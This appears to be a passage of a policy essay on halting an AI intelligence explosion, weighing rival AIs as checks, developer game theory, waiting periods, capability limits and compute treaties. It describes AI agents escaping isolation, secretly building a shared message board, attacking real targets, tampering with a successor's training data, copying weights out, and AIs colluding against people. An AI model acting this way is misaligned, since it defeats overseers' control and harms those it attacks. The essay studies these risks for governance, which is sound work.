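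Rival AIs of similar strength can prevent any one of them from taking over alone, but only if they hold a lot of power themselves. This tends to give the AIs an advantage over everyone else if they coordinate. For example, if only developer Beta's AI can protect a power grid from developer Alpha's AI, people depend on both systems, and the two may be able to defeat everyone else by working together.

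This doesn't always follow, because the AIs might have no way to reach an agreement. Carlsmith thinks keeping them from coordinating could be an important defence while AIs are only somewhat more capable than people, but he expects it to be difficult with superintelligences. It has already proved difficult with weaker systems, since OpenAI's agents built a message board when they were supposed to be working in isolation. People could also rely less on AI agents for defence, and more on ordinary software they can check or on AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own.

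Cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent a correlated advantage. If the first attempt to seize power were visible, other AIs might follow because they wanted a share of the winnings or feared that people would tighten control over all of them if the attempt failed. Rivalry between the AIs would not necessarily help people either, since people could lose control of the world to several systems fighting one another.

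People can deal with takeover attempts that are far apart. If an AI escapes every six months and removing all its copies takes two months, the attempts never overlap. But if AI progresses ten times as fast and escapes become ten times as frequent, one will happen about every 18 days, and people who still need two months for each will be dealing with three or four at once. A fast takeoff can therefore turn a series of manageable failures into a short-term correlated takeover.

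### Rival AIs as a check

Some people would still rather have several powerful AIs than one. According to McCluskey's response, *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* says that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that concentrating AI in one project creates a single point of failure and an obvious target for attack or extortion. It also argues that one organisation will usually put less effort into attacking its own system to find faults than a field of competitors would, so a deceptive AI could fool that organisation more easily.

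The break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports this view, since neither the victim's monitoring system nor the open-weight model that helped reconstruct the attack had to be as capable as the attackers. But a weaker AI might have missed agents that tried harder to hide.

Less encouragingly, none of the attacking agents tried to alert a human, so having many agents present doesn't guarantee that one will raise the alarm. But these agents were all working for the same company on similar tasks, so the result doesn't show that Beta's AI would keep quiet about Alpha's.

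A rival's AI could hold a failed system in check only if it were strong enough to affect the outcome and had a reason to oppose that system. An aligned AI would have a reason, and a misaligned AI with different goals might too, since it would compete with the failed system for computers and electricity. Whether people could rely on conflict between misaligned AIs is much more controversial.

### Bargains that leave people out

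In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky objects that superintelligences would settle their conflicts with one another and leave people out of the deal. He expects them to come close to a Pareto-efficient agreement, in which no party could gain more without another losing.

For example, two misaligned superintelligences want the same resources, worth 100. If they fight, the fight destroys 20 and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40. If they split everything evenly without fighting, each gets 50. They could instead set aside 10 for people and get 45 each. Neither cares about people, so both prefer the deal that gives people nothing.

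Existing laws wouldn't protect people from rival AIs, because the AIs could agree to replace those laws. Yudkowsky compares the hope that rival AIs will restrain one another to expecting several different poisons to "neutralize each other". He adds that the balance of power would itself have to work the first time, because failure would leave no chance to try again.

But he assumes that nobody knows how to align any superintelligence. If one of the two AIs in the example were aligned, it could use its share for people's benefit, and the other would have to accept this or fight. An aligned rival would therefore be valuable even if it couldn't defeat the failed system, as long as it was strong enough to demand a share.

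One reply to Yudkowsky is that AIs early in a takeoff may be no better at bargaining with each other than people are. Human enemies often fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have, because each misjudges the other's strength or doubts that the other will keep its promises. Superintelligences might avoid this by inspecting each other's code, but if weaker AIs can't, developers could play them off against one another. This would work only until the AIs became good enough at bargaining, which might take years in a slow takeoff and weeks in a fast one.

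Another reply is that people might have something to trade. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 pages of research or make 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one page or make one repair. The AI gives up ten pages for each repair it makes, and the person gives up only one. The AI is much better at both jobs, but it still gains if it can trade people less than ten pages for each repair. Economists call this comparative advantage. It gives the AI a reason to trade, but not to respect people's property if it can take it, and the land and electricity that people use might be worth more to it than their work.

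A third reply is that powerful agents with conflicting aims often avoid or tolerate one another. This is true of many countries and animals, though mostly where each could seriously harm the other. European colonial powers fought one another for centuries but often left their local allies out of the peace terms.

The replies are most convincing for the early part of a takeoff, when AIs may still bargain badly and people still control things the AIs need. During that time, rival AIs might help people catch a failed system. Relying on them afterwards would be much riskier, unless at least one was aligned.

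### When a rival should stop too

Even if Alpha finds the fault, shuts everything down and recovers every copy, the danger returns as soon as another developer builds a system with the same fault.

*Against racing to AGI* describes the competition between two developers as a game. Initially, each developer gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both hold back than if both race.

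The paper then lowers the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the advantage is uncertain. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, though, a developer still has no reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper's case for restraint therefore depends on the expected further benefits of cooperation, which would break the tie. The paper also leaves open what to do about a rival that is certain to race, partly because human extinction may be much worse than losing.

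A visible failure could change the game far more than these adjustments do. Suppose that Alpha has halted its project after discovering that its system was misaligned. Two other developers, Beta and Gamma, are equally close to building AGI. Each of their systems has a one in five chance of being misaligned too, and if either developer continues with a misaligned system, there is a disaster and everyone loses 100 points. If there is no disaster, the first developer to build AGI gets 10 points and the other gets 4. If both continue, they are equally likely to come first. If both stop until they understand Alpha's failure, each gets 8.

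The table gives Beta's average score. "Shared fault" means the two systems are either both misaligned or both sound, and "separate faults" means misalignment in one does not make misalignment in the other more likely.

| | Gamma stops | Gamma presses on, shared fault | Gamma presses on, separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta stops** | 8 | −16.8 | −16.8 |
| **Beta presses on** | −12 | −14.4 | −31.5 |

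Beta should clearly stop if Gamma does. By pressing on alone, it would risk a disaster in order to gain 2 points.

If Gamma continues, Beta's best choice depends on whether any fault would be shared. With separate faults, a second system raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 36 per cent, so Beta should stop even though Gamma won't. With a shared fault, Beta's system adds no risk, because either both systems are sound or Gamma's will cause the disaster anyway, so Beta might as well try to win. Developers therefore have less reason to stop alone when a fault is shared, and it is more important that they all stop together.

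If Beta and Gamma share a fault, stopping gives Beta the better average score as long as there is at least an 11 per cent chance that Gamma will stop too. The threshold is low because Beta loses only 2.4 points if it stops alone, but 20 if it continues alone.

All this assumes that Beta believes the chance of misalignment is one in five. Suppose it believes the chance is only 1 per cent. If Gamma stops, Beta expects 8.9 points from pressing on and 8 from stopping. If Gamma presses on and the fault is shared, Beta expects 5.9 points from pressing on and 3.0 from stopping. The two are then back in a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at a little under 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but in any game of this kind a developer that sees a rival fail has to judge whether the same thing could happen to its own system.

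Beta would also have to make this judgement quickly. If it is 12 days behind Alpha, it has 12 days to learn what went wrong and find out what Gamma intends. An agreement made in advance would save some of that time.

### Whether the rival's system has the same fault

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, read much of the same research and hire one another's staff. They also face similar pressure to make models persistent, a trait that was closely connected with the misbehaviour at OpenAI. These similarities make shared faults more likely, although differences in training data, safety training and the instructions companies give their models reduce that likelihood.

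Such faults would also affect how well rivals could contain a failed system. Suppose Alpha's system is misaligned and there are three rival systems. If faults are independent and each rival has a one in five chance of being misaligned, the chance that all three are misaligned is less than 1 per cent, so people would almost certainly have at least one aligned AI to help them. If the fault is fully shared, all three rivals would be misaligned too, and people would have no aligned AI to help them.

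In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic responded by starting a search of its own records and stopping all its cybersecurity evaluations. It found its first three incidents the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

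This was a quick response, but stopping a set of tests is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a company's research. Anthropic also emphasised that OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection left open by mistake. It described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. These differences were real, but by September the company had judged that its models' behaviour was misaligned too. Developers who look for reasons to think a rival's failure doesn't apply to them will usually find some.

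Even models from a single company can behave differently. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The incidents involved only six test runs, in three different scenarios, so they can't establish that newer models are safer. They do suggest that a fault in one model can be weaker or absent in another trained by similar methods.

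A rival that stops to look for the fault may weaken its defences against the system that has already failed. Beta might reasonably stop training its next model and keep using an older, better understood one to protect networks and search for escaped copies. In a fast takeoff, however, if Alpha's system were still running and improving, it would soon outclass that older model.

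## Whether a halt can be arranged before the explosion begins

A halt improvised during an intelligence explosion may come too late, whoever attempts it. Several recent proposals would prepare the halt in advance or slow the explosion down. Both approaches reduce how much progress an AI makes between the first visible sign of a fault and an effective halt. Cutting the response time from ten weeks to one would reduce that progress to a tenth, as would slowing the explosion tenfold. Doing both would reduce it to a hundredth.

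### A legal wait before a new model builds the next

The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would apply to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Officials would therefore hear of a fault sooner and already have the legal authority to act. In the earlier illustration, hearing of the fault and obtaining that authority took an unprepared government about five weeks.

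The most novel part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company would be barred from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which could be lengthened over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

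Häggström calculates that the 14-day version would add little time. If Anthropic could still stop its AI for six more generations, and if research stopped completely during each wait, the waits would add 84 days. Under the same assumptions, 60-day waits would add almost a year, but research wouldn't stop. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because the company kept working with its best permitted AI, which was only slightly worse than the one on hold.

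During a 60-day wait to use a new model, a company can keep doing research with the old one. If the new model would make research 30 per cent faster, the old one does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 46, so the wait delays the company by 14 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows an explosion most when each model is much better than the last, but even then by less than the length of the wait. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two.

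A waiting period adds more response time. In the earlier example, M3 was tampering with the training data of its successor, M4. Under a 60-day rule, engineers would have had two months to examine M3 before it could work on M4. But M3 would still have been running. Anthropic's version allows a new model to do safety and security work during the wait, and a model with that access might copy itself to outside servers. A model that recognises tests could also behave well for 60 days and then begin work on its successor.

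### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable.

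When nobody can agree, a project now continues until someone shows that it is faulty. At one of these limits, it would instead stop until the developer showed that it was safe, even if nobody had noticed a fault. These limits also take effect more often as progress accelerates, whereas a waiting period stays the same length. If the limits were six months of progress apart at today's pace, a developer moving ten times as fast would reach a new one every 18 days. The developer would then want its safeguards approved within days, and testers are easier to fool when they are in a hurry.

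Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal does leave open who decides when to raise the limits, and a limit that developers can raise whenever they feel confident restrains nobody. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes's criticism would be much weaker if an outside body decided when to raise the limits.

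Any such limit needs a measurement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 1/5 lowers its perplexity to 5. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), so probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4.

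Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its model by the method OpenAI paused after the break-in at Hugging Face.

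Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time, which were far from superintelligent.

### Pausing research inside data centres

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. A pause would stop the jobs that improve the next model, while hospitals, banks and other customers kept their AI services. These preparations wouldn't slow an explosion until someone ordered a pause, but they would make the last step of the response faster and much less disruptive.

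A cheaper halt is also easier to justify. In the earlier example, withdrawing a company's best system was justified if there was at least a 5 per cent chance that the fault was real. If pausing only the research jobs cost a tenth as much and worked equally well, a 0.5 per cent chance would be enough. But it might be less effective, because a misaligned system could keep acting through the services left running.

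Operators would also have to tell automated AI research apart from customers' work. An AI agent writing research code uses the same chips, and perhaps the same model, as one writing a customer's accounting software. Unless companies labelled or separated the jobs beforehand, an operator might have to stop everything or trust the developer's account of what was running. Chan and colleagues also want developers to run some automated research on isolated networks, which would make it easier to find and switch off.

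A more direct way to slow AI development would be to limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. If a government could enforce a limit of one year's ordinary progress per year, capabilities would advance by no more than 90 days' worth of ordinary progress during a 90-day response. To enforce that limit, the government would need a better measure of capability than perplexity.

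### An agreement to stop building towards superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, would rather prevent the explosion than slow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades. People could keep using existing models.

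The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The agreement would prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

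Each side would expect the other to hide chips, so intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would need constant physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that reported how each chip was being used.

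Counting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical improvement of about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 432 do now, and eventually ordinary home computers might be dangerous. The agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens the monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, and others could report violations.

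If countries agreed to a halt before the explosion began, they would need time to stop a country that broke the agreement, rather than time to respond to a failed project. If they found a secret project, they could use diplomacy and sanctions, and then more forceful means. A government that openly left the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time it needed to a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already rely on.

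Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of its own development. They warn that once such AI exists, governments must also control how people run it, which requires more invasive monitoring than their agreement provides. AI already does a growing share of AI development at Anthropic, so the agreement would be harder to make effective now than when they wrote it.

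### A slower path and what Washington and Beijing have said

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is an alternative to a complete halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes it as an ambitious international effort, within a wider set of policies, to pace AI development, which means controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear. In the scenario, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home, but Lifland and colleagues think it may be better in reality to start with national rules and extend them abroad.

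Lifland doubts that a national slowdown could make the risk very small, arguing that it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

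| Proposal | Effect on the speed of progress | Effect on the response time |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day waiting period | Modest, with superintelligence about four months later in one model | Gives testers two months before a model helps build its successor |
| Limits relative to people | Progress stops at each limit until the developer shows its safeguards are sufficient | Nobody has to find a fault at a limit, but a fault between limits still needs a halt |
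| Workload pauses | None until someone orders one | Shortens the final step and makes weaker evidence sufficient |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Slows progress in all participating countries | Leaves more time for each step of a response |
| MIRI's agreement | Stops progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Countries must detect and stop a violator instead of a failed project |

Governments have agreed to much less than this. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement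 in any written statement after the talks.

These remarks don't commit either country to count chips, admit inspectors or stop anything. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September and Amodei welcomed, is more concrete. It could save days if an American system escaped to servers in China, provided someone in Washington already knew about the escape.

### Whether a pause would make the later takeoff faster

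Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could cause the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent. During the pause, chip-makers would keep producing chips that developers could not use for larger models. When it ended, developers could jump straight to larger models, skipping the intermediate systems people might have learned from.

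The end of a pause could bring a very large jump in the computing power available to a developer. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times the computing power. If researchers also kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year without training large models, the algorithms would be 27 times as efficient by then. Together, these gains could give a developer the equivalent of 216 times as much computing power. A company that had automated its research could also use the extra chips to run more AI researchers from the first day after the pause.

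MIRI's ban on research would remove the factor of 27 if it worked, leaving the factor of eight. Governments could also release the additional computing power in steps. If they doubled the permitted scale of training every six months, for example, developers would take 18 months to use the eightfold increase. A pause might reduce the demand for chips, though companies would still buy them to run existing models.

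A planned release helps only if the pause ends as planned. If one country left suddenly, the others might abandon their limits the same week and race with the chips and research they had accumulated. Belrose's objection is therefore most serious for a pause that covers training but not chips or research, and that governments may be unable to maintain. A 60-day waiting period is too short for much to accumulate, but it also gains little time.

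Belrose also argued that alignment research needs feedback from increasingly capable models, so a pause would slow safety work too. Researchers would still have plenty to study, but the faults of much stronger systems may not appear in the models they already have. Long pauses therefore have diminishing returns. Scher and colleagues would end a pause only after researchers had built up a record of solving alignment problems over years, which may be hard to do with old models alone.

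In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that he thought the safest combination was to reach AGI early and then have a slow takeoff, partly because there would be fewer spare chips and partly because coordination might be easier. This is a reason to start early only if developers then move slowly, and they have since bought chips as fast as they could. Chan and colleagues note that frontier companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The early start has already happened, and the proposals above are attempts to make the takeoff slow.

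### Whether a pause would favour careless developers

Safety measures take money and time, so a company needs a lead over its competitors to adopt them. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading companies stopped, the others would catch up and all of them would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. The writer Scott Alexander has made a similar case against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the idea that companies and their staff should stop whether or not anyone else does.

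Alexander's first choice, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause that all companies and governments agree on. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants careful companies to stay ahead, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them at the last possible moment. Buterin (2026) answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win, and that everyone who follows it accelerates, believing they are the good ones. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

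A company that halts can limit its losses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company halt its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. At today's pace, a company three months ahead would lose about a third of its lead in a four-week trial. If rivals were moving ten times as fast, it would lose the whole lead and fall far behind. A company could therefore offer such a trial before an explosion, but hardly during one.

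Irving warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. A pause that depends on others can fail because each company waits for clearer proof that the rest have stopped. A law would solve this within one country but not abroad. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a pause would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would delay Chinese companies from catching up but wouldn't prevent it.

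### Who would hold the power to halt

A government able to halt AI development could misuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let it slow every company except a favourite. Letting a company write the rules carries a similar risk, because a company can be sincere about the danger of AI and still prefer rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

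The larger fear is surveillance. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. MIRI's agreement would require monitoring of specialised chips and a limited number of researchers, not everybody's computer. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain power that nobody could check.

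Their comparison is reasonable, but the two dangers are not equally certain. The inspectors and their files would exist as soon as the agreement began, while the dictatorship they are meant to prevent might never come. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries. It would also help to set an expiry date for domestic powers and to apply any halt to all companies with similar systems, so that a government could not easily exempt one it favoured.

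### Choosing the moment

All these measures need a rule for when they apply. If a halt begins too early, most people will see a useful technology and no emergency, but if it begins too late, the system may already be able to prevent it. Decker wrote in November 2026 that AI had no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. Christiano gave a warning about the same three years that month. Decker may therefore consider a halt absurdly early when Christiano considers it almost too late.

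Choosing an intermediate time for the halt still leaves a risk of acting too early or too late. Suppose experts think that the first dangerous system is equally likely to be any of the next ten generations. If governments halt before the first generation, they avoid the danger, but there is a 90% chance that that generation would have been harmless. If they plan to halt after the fifth, there is a 50% chance that the dangerous system will arrive before the halt. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

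When progress is faster, the halt also has to begin at an earlier stage of development. If progress is ten times as fast as it is today, a government that needs ten weeks to halt a project must start when the system is still almost two years from the dangerous point at today's pace. At that stage, the system may look quite safe to officials.

Each signal that could trigger a halt has a weakness. The number of operations used in training is easy to define, but the dangerous level falls as algorithms improve. Test scores measure capability more directly, but companies can train their models for the tests. The share of research done by AI, or the pace of improvement, comes closest to measuring an explosion, but outsiders depend on the company for the data. A serious accident would persuade the most people, but it may be the disaster that the halt was meant to prevent.

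If July's models had already met Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress, as METR thought plausible, a halt tied to the company's November announcement would have begun about four months late. At the doubled pace METR estimated, the company would have made eight months' worth of progress in that time.

A waiting period avoids part of the problem because it applies to every significantly better model, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. For stronger measures, governments could respond to weak signals with small, reversible steps and to strong signals with larger ones. If agents were found using an unexplained message board, one set of tests might stop automatically. If a copy of the weights was on an unknown server, the government might pause all frontier research in the country until investigators had found the copy. Mistaken halts would then disrupt little enough for people to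 tolerate them, as long as the weak signals came before a copy of the weights had got out.
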